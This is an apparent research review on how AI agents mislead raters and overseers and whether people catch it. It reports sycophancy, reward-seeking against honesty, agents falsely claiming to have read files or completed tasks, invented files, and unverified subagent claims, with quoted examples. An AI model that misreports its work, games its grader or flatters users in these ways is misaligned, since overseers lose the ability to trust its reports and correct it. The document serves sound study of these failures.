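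### Experiments on misleading raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Live ratings would have cost too much, so training scored the answers to questions with reward models fitted to earlier human judgements, and the programs by whether they passed the two easiest tests. Afterwards, 45 people judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

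| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. When answering questions, the trained models invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and incorrect programs could still pass every test a judge wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

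These numbers now look much less representative of ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the ICLR conference's blog track, examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models were not given the passages. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound convincing instead.

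Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question experiments with full passages and a newer model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original setup. They didn't repeat the human judging or the training on programs, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

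They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the experiment gives little evidence of how strongly that incentive acts in a normal training run. In other words, the original result applies best to a model that can't reach the right answer, which is roughly the office agent's situation when it runs out of steps.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users instead of paid raters. They had language models play the users and trained Llama 3 8B on the ratings over several rounds. In one scenario, a booking assistant's tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the tool calls and tended to mark down replies that mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to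 carry on as though it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another scenario, simulated users asked for support with harmful impulses, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from details of their background. It encouraged them and gave the others sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

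Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. Their results show that a model can learn through training to find a small group of exploitable users, but not how large that group is among real users.

### The GPT-4o update

Real users' ratings played a part in a failure at OpenAI a few months later. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

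OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, as well as changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It doesn't report how much each change contributed, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

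The release checks failed in a related way. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Those users seemed to like the model, but a test that measures approval can't easily detect that a model has become too good at winning it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because users had reacted well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

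OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user tests looked good.

### Approval of harmful agreement

Other evidence suggests that the users who liked that update weren't unusual. In the 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than less agreeable ones. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and honesty. The results held whether people imagined a situation or talked to the model live.

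Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations on Claude.ai that could weaken a person's judgement. These included conversations in which the model confirmed a user's story of being persecuted, told the user whether a partner was "toxic", or wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Even the most common type of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

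In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The ratings also don't prove that users wanted to be misled, since someone in distress may have valued a warm reply, but a training system that counts ratings can't distinguish between these reasons.

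Some people later regretted messages the model had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, so they would probably have given another thumbs-up if asked again later.

These studies concern personal advice, whereas a manager whose agent agrees that a dispute is over can check the records, and may eventually hear from the client's lawyer if it isn't.

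### Learning what the grader wants

A model can earn approval through habits that happened to work in training, such as confident wording. It can also learn to work out what its grader (the person or program that scores its output) rewards, and supply that. The two kinds of learning look identical until the grader's criteria change or conflict with what someone else wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They taught these beliefs through further training rather than stating the grader's wishes in a prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test.

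They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one version, OpenAI's automated grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted and never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

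gap = (share using double quotes when the grader wants them) − (share using them when the users want them)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. If it uses double quotes 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points. For most comparisons, the team used log-odds instead of percentages, so that gaps between rates near 0% or 100% wouldn't look artificially small.

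Two of the parties must have conflicting tastes. In early trials that described only one party's taste, models often inferred that the others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please the user.

The team applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, from a branch that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three matters of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

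Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
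| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the late stage, the model was honest mostly when it believed that honesty would score well. In one transcript, which the team picked as a striking example, the model wrote that using the tool would be "explicit deception" and then used it. The pattern was similar in a second task, about falsifying regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that models from later training stages side more with the grader because satisfying it earns reward in almost every training task, whatever that task rewards, while a narrower habit earns reward only in some. More training therefore gives a model more chances to learn the general strategy. They checked other explanations, such as models from later stages absorbing the documents better, and found none that adequately accounted for the rise. Consistent with this hypothesis, training that had led gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI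 model, to cheat on coding tests raised its average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The grader in the documents was a program, so the study doesn't show how a model responds to an office manager's ratings. It is still a reason to be careful with tests of honesty, since a reward-seeking model may pass one because it predicts that the test rewards honesty. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, link the finding to false reports of finished work, but they measured only the reports, not their cause.

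### Making the honest report pay

In the worked case, the false claim got more approval because the manager rarely caught it in time and often disliked the honest alternative. Developers can try to change either of these.

Asking for the rating later can catch more false claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. They scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

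When raters scored the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and showed the rater the result before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating no longer improved its ratings.

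Language models played the customers and raters in training, though a user study with real people also favoured the method. The test covered advice chatbots, not agents. An office agent's mistakes may take months to surface, and some never will. Simulating the consequences also requires knowing what the agent did, which a false report leaves out.

A critic model could help the rater judge the work by pointing out possible errors, with the person still deciding. If it raised the manager's catch rate from 20% to 40%, the false claim's average reward would fall from 0.72 to 0.54, below the 0.60 for honesty. Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024 developed critics of this kind. The errors that matter here are subtle and misleading. Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders's team tested its critic on such errors, but that most work on helping raters has not. For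 an agent, the critic would also need the trace, since a report that 400 files were checked can look correct when the agent opened only 370.

Developers can also reward admissions of failure, which doesn't require anyone to become more alert. Raising the approval of honest admissions from 60% to 80% cuts the break-even catch rate from 33% to 11%. But if an admission earned 0.95 and finished work 0.90, the agent would do better to stop early and admit failure. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to ask questions instead of making edits that might lose reward. An admission should therefore earn less than finished work, and somebody has to check that it does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents some tasks that can't be done, such as summarising a deleted file, so that the right answer is known in advance. They propose this for monitoring agents and don't report a trial, but the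 same tasks could be used to reward honest admissions.

Mixing user ratings with other signals has been tested more, with uneven results. Williams and colleagues added existing safety data to their chatbot's training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to stop the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model behaved badly. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to steer people away from booking, a subtler tactic. Because that assistant used a tool, this test of a remedy came closest to an agent's work, but the conversations were short and the users were simulated.

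Zhao and colleagues rewarded their customer-service agents mainly for task success and only partly for simulated users' reactions, so the agents had less to gain from pleasing the user. But they didn't test whether the agents became more honest.

A check on the result would have caught the booking assistant's lie. In the office, the equivalent is comparing some of the agent's reports with their traces before recording any reward. If the comparison always exposed a false claim and the manager caught none, checking a third of the reports at random would be enough to remove the advantage in the worked case. With a penalty of −1, checking about one in six would be enough. The agent would still learn from whatever the check measures. If the check counts only whether the agent opened all 400 files, training will reward opening them, even if the agent never looks for a dispute.

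## Do agents' reports match what the agents did?

An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own trace shows it did not do. For example, an office agent might stop after 370 of 400 client files and write "I checked every file."

An agent's messages can be wrong in other ways. If the agent opens a contract and misreads the date, it has made a factual mistake, but it did open the file. If it keeps a file because the name contains "urgent" and then says it kept the file because it was recent, its explanation is unfaithful: it leaves out the real reason for the decision. An agent is deliberately deceptive only if it knows a statement is false and makes it in order to mislead. An overclaim can be deceptive, but the agent might also have lost count, or have a habit of ending its reports with a reassuring sentence.

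Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by comparing the agent's claim with the record of what reached it through its tools, so nobody has to choose between these explanations. If the agent claims to have read 400 files and no text from 30 of them reached it, the claim is false whatever the agent intended. Overclaiming is also separate from the quality of the work, since an agent can overclaim and still leave exactly the right files in the folder, or do the job badly and describe it honestly.

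The comparison needs a trace that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Five long reviews

In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, which applies this comparison to five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240), and plan a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519). Each task asked for a one-page brief and an account of how the agent had scoped its review. Nothing was broken or missing, and the prompts did not pressure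 the agent to hide anything. Every collection fitted in every proprietary model's context window.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex.

A program counted a file as touched if a tool returned at least one line found only in that file. A single search result was enough, but a file name was not. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the runs with untouched files. It received the agent's final message, any saved report and the list of touched and untouched files, and sorted the runs by what the agent had told the user.

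| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | |
| It left files untouched and disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |
| It left files untouched and didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It claimed to have read files it never touched | 409 | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs were misleading. Even if agents had claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true.

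Agents often claimed to have read far more than they had. Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had not accessed 46 of them. Agents that had seen under 10% of the material were about as likely to claim a full review as agents that had seen almost all of it.

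An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, in one review of the proofs, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line. It called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of those, claimed a full review | Of those, didn't disclose the gap | Misleading in total |
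|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
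| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

The models differ mainly in how they mislead. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely to have done a full review, but it usually didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always described its coverage, but the description was false more often than not. Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models that left a review incomplete were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose it.

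The judge's verdicts were stable. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, and it reached the same verdict every time in 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to disclose the gap, which doesn't affect the total for misleading runs. Repeating the judgement can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, but the judge didn't have to work out which files the agent had read.

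### Missed defects

The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read all 100 files but had not touched 22 of them. One of those 22 contained the only planted defect, a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off.

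Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so the false claim isn't what makes an agent miss a defect. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more defects (76.8%) than agents that made the false claim, partly because many of their runs came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and that someone still had to check the rest.

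### Is it unfair to penalise sampling?

A person with 519 planning documents would probably search them or read a sample, and an agent may reasonably do the same. Smyth and colleagues accept this, so they count a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. They never judge an agent to have overclaimed because it read only part of a touched file, and they count an agent that reads a sample and says so as honest.

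This answers the objection for the 52.8% of incomplete runs with a false claim, because an agent can sample without claiming that it read everything. The answer is weaker for omissions, because an agent might accurately describe a targeted search without listing what it skipped, even though it was asked in the prompt how it scoped the review. The 67.9% figure for runs with untouched files measures coverage, and some of those reviews may have been sensible.

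The lenient rule also accepts some false claims. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the benchmark counted this as a complete review.

A bigger limitation is the choice of tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They used large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews. An agent fixing one function may report its work much more accurately.

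### Claims passed on from subagents

An agent can delegate part of a job to subagents, which are other agents it starts and directs. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation on six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
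| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports because more reviews were complete. When a review was incomplete, however, the agent was less likely to disclose the gap. The drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, since the GPT models misled users in nearly all of their incomplete reviews even without delegation.

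One possible reason is that the main agent sees only what its subagents send back. Suppose the office agent gives each of four subagents 100 files, and one of them opens 80 and replies "all 100 checked". The main agent may then repeat the claim in good faith. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

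OverclaimBench added the subagents' tool calls to the main agent's trace, so it could detect a gap between what was reported and what the subagents did. A manager who sees only the main agent's trace would find a message confirming that all the files had been checked.

### What "I checked every file" leaves open

The office folder is about as large as the OverclaimBench collections, so the manager has good reason to question the sentence. "Checked" could mean that the agent listed the file's name, searched it for the word "dispute", read its first page, or compared the client with a list of open disputes. Only that comparison would reliably protect the disputed files. The manager should also ask which files the agent didn't open, and whether it opened the others itself or relied on a subagent.

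A better report would be "I opened 370 files and compared each client with the dispute list. I did not open these 30." But asking for such a report isn't enough, since the benchmark's agents had also been asked how they scoped their work. The harness can list the opened files from the tool calls, without relying on the agent's account.

That list would show whether the agent opened a file, but not how carefully it read the file. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, some runs approved it after restating the wrong step in its correct form. Those runs also reported checking the proof line by line and finding every step justified, although the flawed step had no justification. The model had received the text, so a list of opened files would have shown nothing wrong.

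### False reports in real coding sessions

Developers also encounter inaccurate reports in everyday work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, published in May 2026, examined 20,574 sessions for "misalignment episodes", breakdowns that became visible when a developer corrected the agent or objected. A language model found 16,118 of them, and 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that this was false. In over a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often while reporting that it had followed it.

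Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per user message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even if inaccurate self-reports become rarer per message. For example, if episodes fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate self-reports would fall from 4 to 2.5 per 100 messages.

Part of the rise may also come from the data containing more command-line sessions in later months. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions, compared with 20.4% in code editors. Within each group, the share of inaccurate reports rose, but not by a statistically reliable amount.

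The 22.58% isn't comparable to OverclaimBench's 80.4%, because OverclaimBench's figure is a share of incomplete reviews, while the 22.58% is a share of the problems developers complained about. A false report enters the session data only if a developer notices it and objects. Suppose agents make 100 false reports, and developers object to ten of them and to 34 other problems. False reports then make up 23% of the recorded problems. If developers had objected to all 100, the share would be 75%, even with the same agent behavior.

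The session study also uses a broader definition than Smyth and colleagues do. If an agent writes a fix, runs a weak test and wrongly announces that the problem is solved, it has misreported the result, though it may have described its own actions correctly. Smyth and colleagues count this as overclaiming only if something in the trace contradicts the announcement.

### When the agent can't do the job

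OverclaimBench's tasks were all possible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead gave agents 200 tasks with an obstacle in the way, such as a broken tool or a missing file. They use the term "upward deception" for cases where

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trace, goal)

Here Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. The condition holds when the report suggests success and the trace shows failure, so it doesn't require evidence of intent, despite the word "deception". The table gives averages for 11 models from 2025 or earlier.

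| Obstacle | Agent concealed the problem | Agent invented a file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is beside it | 53.6% | |
| There is no download tool | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

In the third row, the agent answered from the similar file without telling the user. Some of the invented files were medical records or policy reports, which the agent saved under the requested name and then analysed as if they were real.

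Guo and colleagues tested four changes to the instructions on three of the models. Removing hints about the file's contents made little difference, and dropping the follow-up task helped somewhat. Telling the models not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format reduced it by 22 to 40 percentage points. A multiple-choice answer leaves little room for "I couldn't open the file", which is a reason for the manager not to ask for a bare yes or no.

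How clearly a tool signals a failure can also affect whether the agent reports it accurately. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up values, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool returned an error, the model never invented a value or a false excuse. When the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value, the model did one or the other 45.3% of the time. The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%, and it fell to 0.87% when an added instruction told the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering.

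In the office, a search of the dispute records might return an empty list with the status "ok" because the agent's login has expired. If the agent then reports "no open disputes", it has described what the tool returned, but the manager will take the report as a fact about the clients.

In Guo and colleagues' study, the broken tools returned error messages, but agents still concealed the failures. Their results may differ from Sethi and colleagues' because of the models or the tasks. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value, while many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required a fixed answer format or a second piece of work that depended on the missing file.

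### Comparing the claim with the outcome

Another way to test an agent's report is to ignore the trace and check what the agent changed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when none exists.

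Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. In 36% of the 1,730 conversations that failed, the agent falsely reported success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may report more accurately when someone else can see the outcome. But telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

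Language models were poor at detecting false success from the conversation. Advani measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification, because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83. A reviewer who read only the most suspicious 10% of conversations would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's, although half of the conversations flagged by the classifier would be false alarms.

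OverclaimBench also used a model as a judge, but a program had already established which files the agent touched. Advani's judges had to determine themselves whether the task had succeeded. A developer who wants a model to check agents' reports should therefore give it established facts to compare the reports with.

### What developers measure

Developers now check for false reports before releasing a model. In June 2026, Anthropic published results from an evaluation in which models summarised a coding session that included failing tests and unfinished features. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

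On OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs. The two evaluations involve different kinds of failure. A failing test produces a message that the model can repeat, but nothing flags an unopened file, so the agent has to compare what it read with what it was supposed to read. Fable 5 may have become much better at reporting visible failures but not much better at noticing gaps in its own work. If so, a low rate on Anthropic's evaluation should do little to reassure the office manager, whose 30 unopened files also triggered no error.

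OpenAI's results suggest a similar limit. Smyth and colleagues recount that the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, which had this training, never concealed that the file to download didn't exist, but it concealed that the download tool was missing 72.5% of the time. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

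Newer models may report their actions more accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure, because it more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the harm to be low.

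OpenAI checks for signs of misalignment in all the tool-using work that GPT-6 Astra does for customers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those warnings cover misaligned behaviour in general, so Astra may still overclaim as often as Sol. OverclaimBench tested neither Astra nor Fable 5.1.

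## Do people notice when an agent's work is wrong?

A false report from an agent does less harm if its reader checks the work and finds the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output unchecked, makes this less likely. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when the office agent recommends deleting a contract and the manager agrees without opening it. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem the system didn't flag, as when the manager reads "I checked every file" and never looks in the folder. Trained people make these mistakes too. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who got a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

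### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including emergencies, to a human operator. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who now only monitors the plant may have become an inexperienced one. When the automation fails, the plant is probably behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

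Attention also fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display they were watching. Making the operator keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A supervisor of very reliable automation therefore gets little practice and has little to look at. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but an agent's mistakes often appear in tidy, plausible work.

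Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. An office manager who gives an agent a job is usually in that position, because the point of handing it over is to do other work.

### A test with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They could submit a solution only after it passed a set of ready-made checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

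Each participant received code for six tasks. In two, the code was correct. In two others, it was visibly wrong, with failed checks and a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

One task was to add up members' approved charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

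The researchers followed each of the 71 attempts from the first extra check to the repair.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Misses at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the ready-made checks alone |
| Checked further | 65 | 23 made only general checks |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 didn't recognise what it meant |
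| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 didn't manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

In most of the 43 misses, the person did some checking of their own. In more than half, that checking was general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 34 of the 43, the person never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. When people did produce such evidence, they fixed the defect in 26 of 35 attempts, so the main difficulty was knowing what to test.

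The office manager could make the same mistake despite good intentions. If the agent has moved 100 files to the recycle bin, five of them under dispute, and the manager opens ten at random, there is about a 42% chance that at least one of the ten is disputed. The manager would still have to recognise it. Searching the bin for each client on the list of disputes would find all five.

### Confidence, effort and time

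In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect (4.30 in the first three tasks) or missed it (4.12).

High confidence was defensible over the session as a whole. If participants got all the other tasks right, about 80% of their solutions met the requirements. But their confidence was barely lower for the solutions that failed them, so a manager who asks "are you sure?" learns very little from the answer.

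Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. People also did not always do better on the tasks they spent longer on. In a task about class timetables, the agent's code wrongly merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, and one of 12 fixed the defect. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task, and nine of 12 fixed its defect.

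People who fixed a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats clicks and keystrokes as a sign of careful review could therefore rate the less careful reviewers as more careful. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the people who fixed a defect from those who missed it.

### How long does a warning last?

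The researchers expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the agent's next piece of work. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that one good result can restore their trust. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 attempts came from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled the rate. Fading alertness also wouldn't explain the whole drop, because it should have returned the rate to about 39%, its level before any failure, and the rate fell to 9%. Either chance played a part, or a good result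 after a failure reassures people more than an unbroken run of good results.

Learning about their own misses may have helped people more. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. More of their checks concerned something the task required (63%, up from 50%), and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%), though they didn't check more frequently. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also explain part of the improvement. In ordinary work, a person may not learn about a missed defect for months, if at all.

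### Skill at the work, not experience with agents

People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and beginners 17%. These rates are rough because the advanced group had only seven people and the beginner group six. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

People who often gave agents multistep tasks were not measurably more thorough or successful than those who rarely did. For the office job, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows the clients over one who knows the software, although the study tested only programming.

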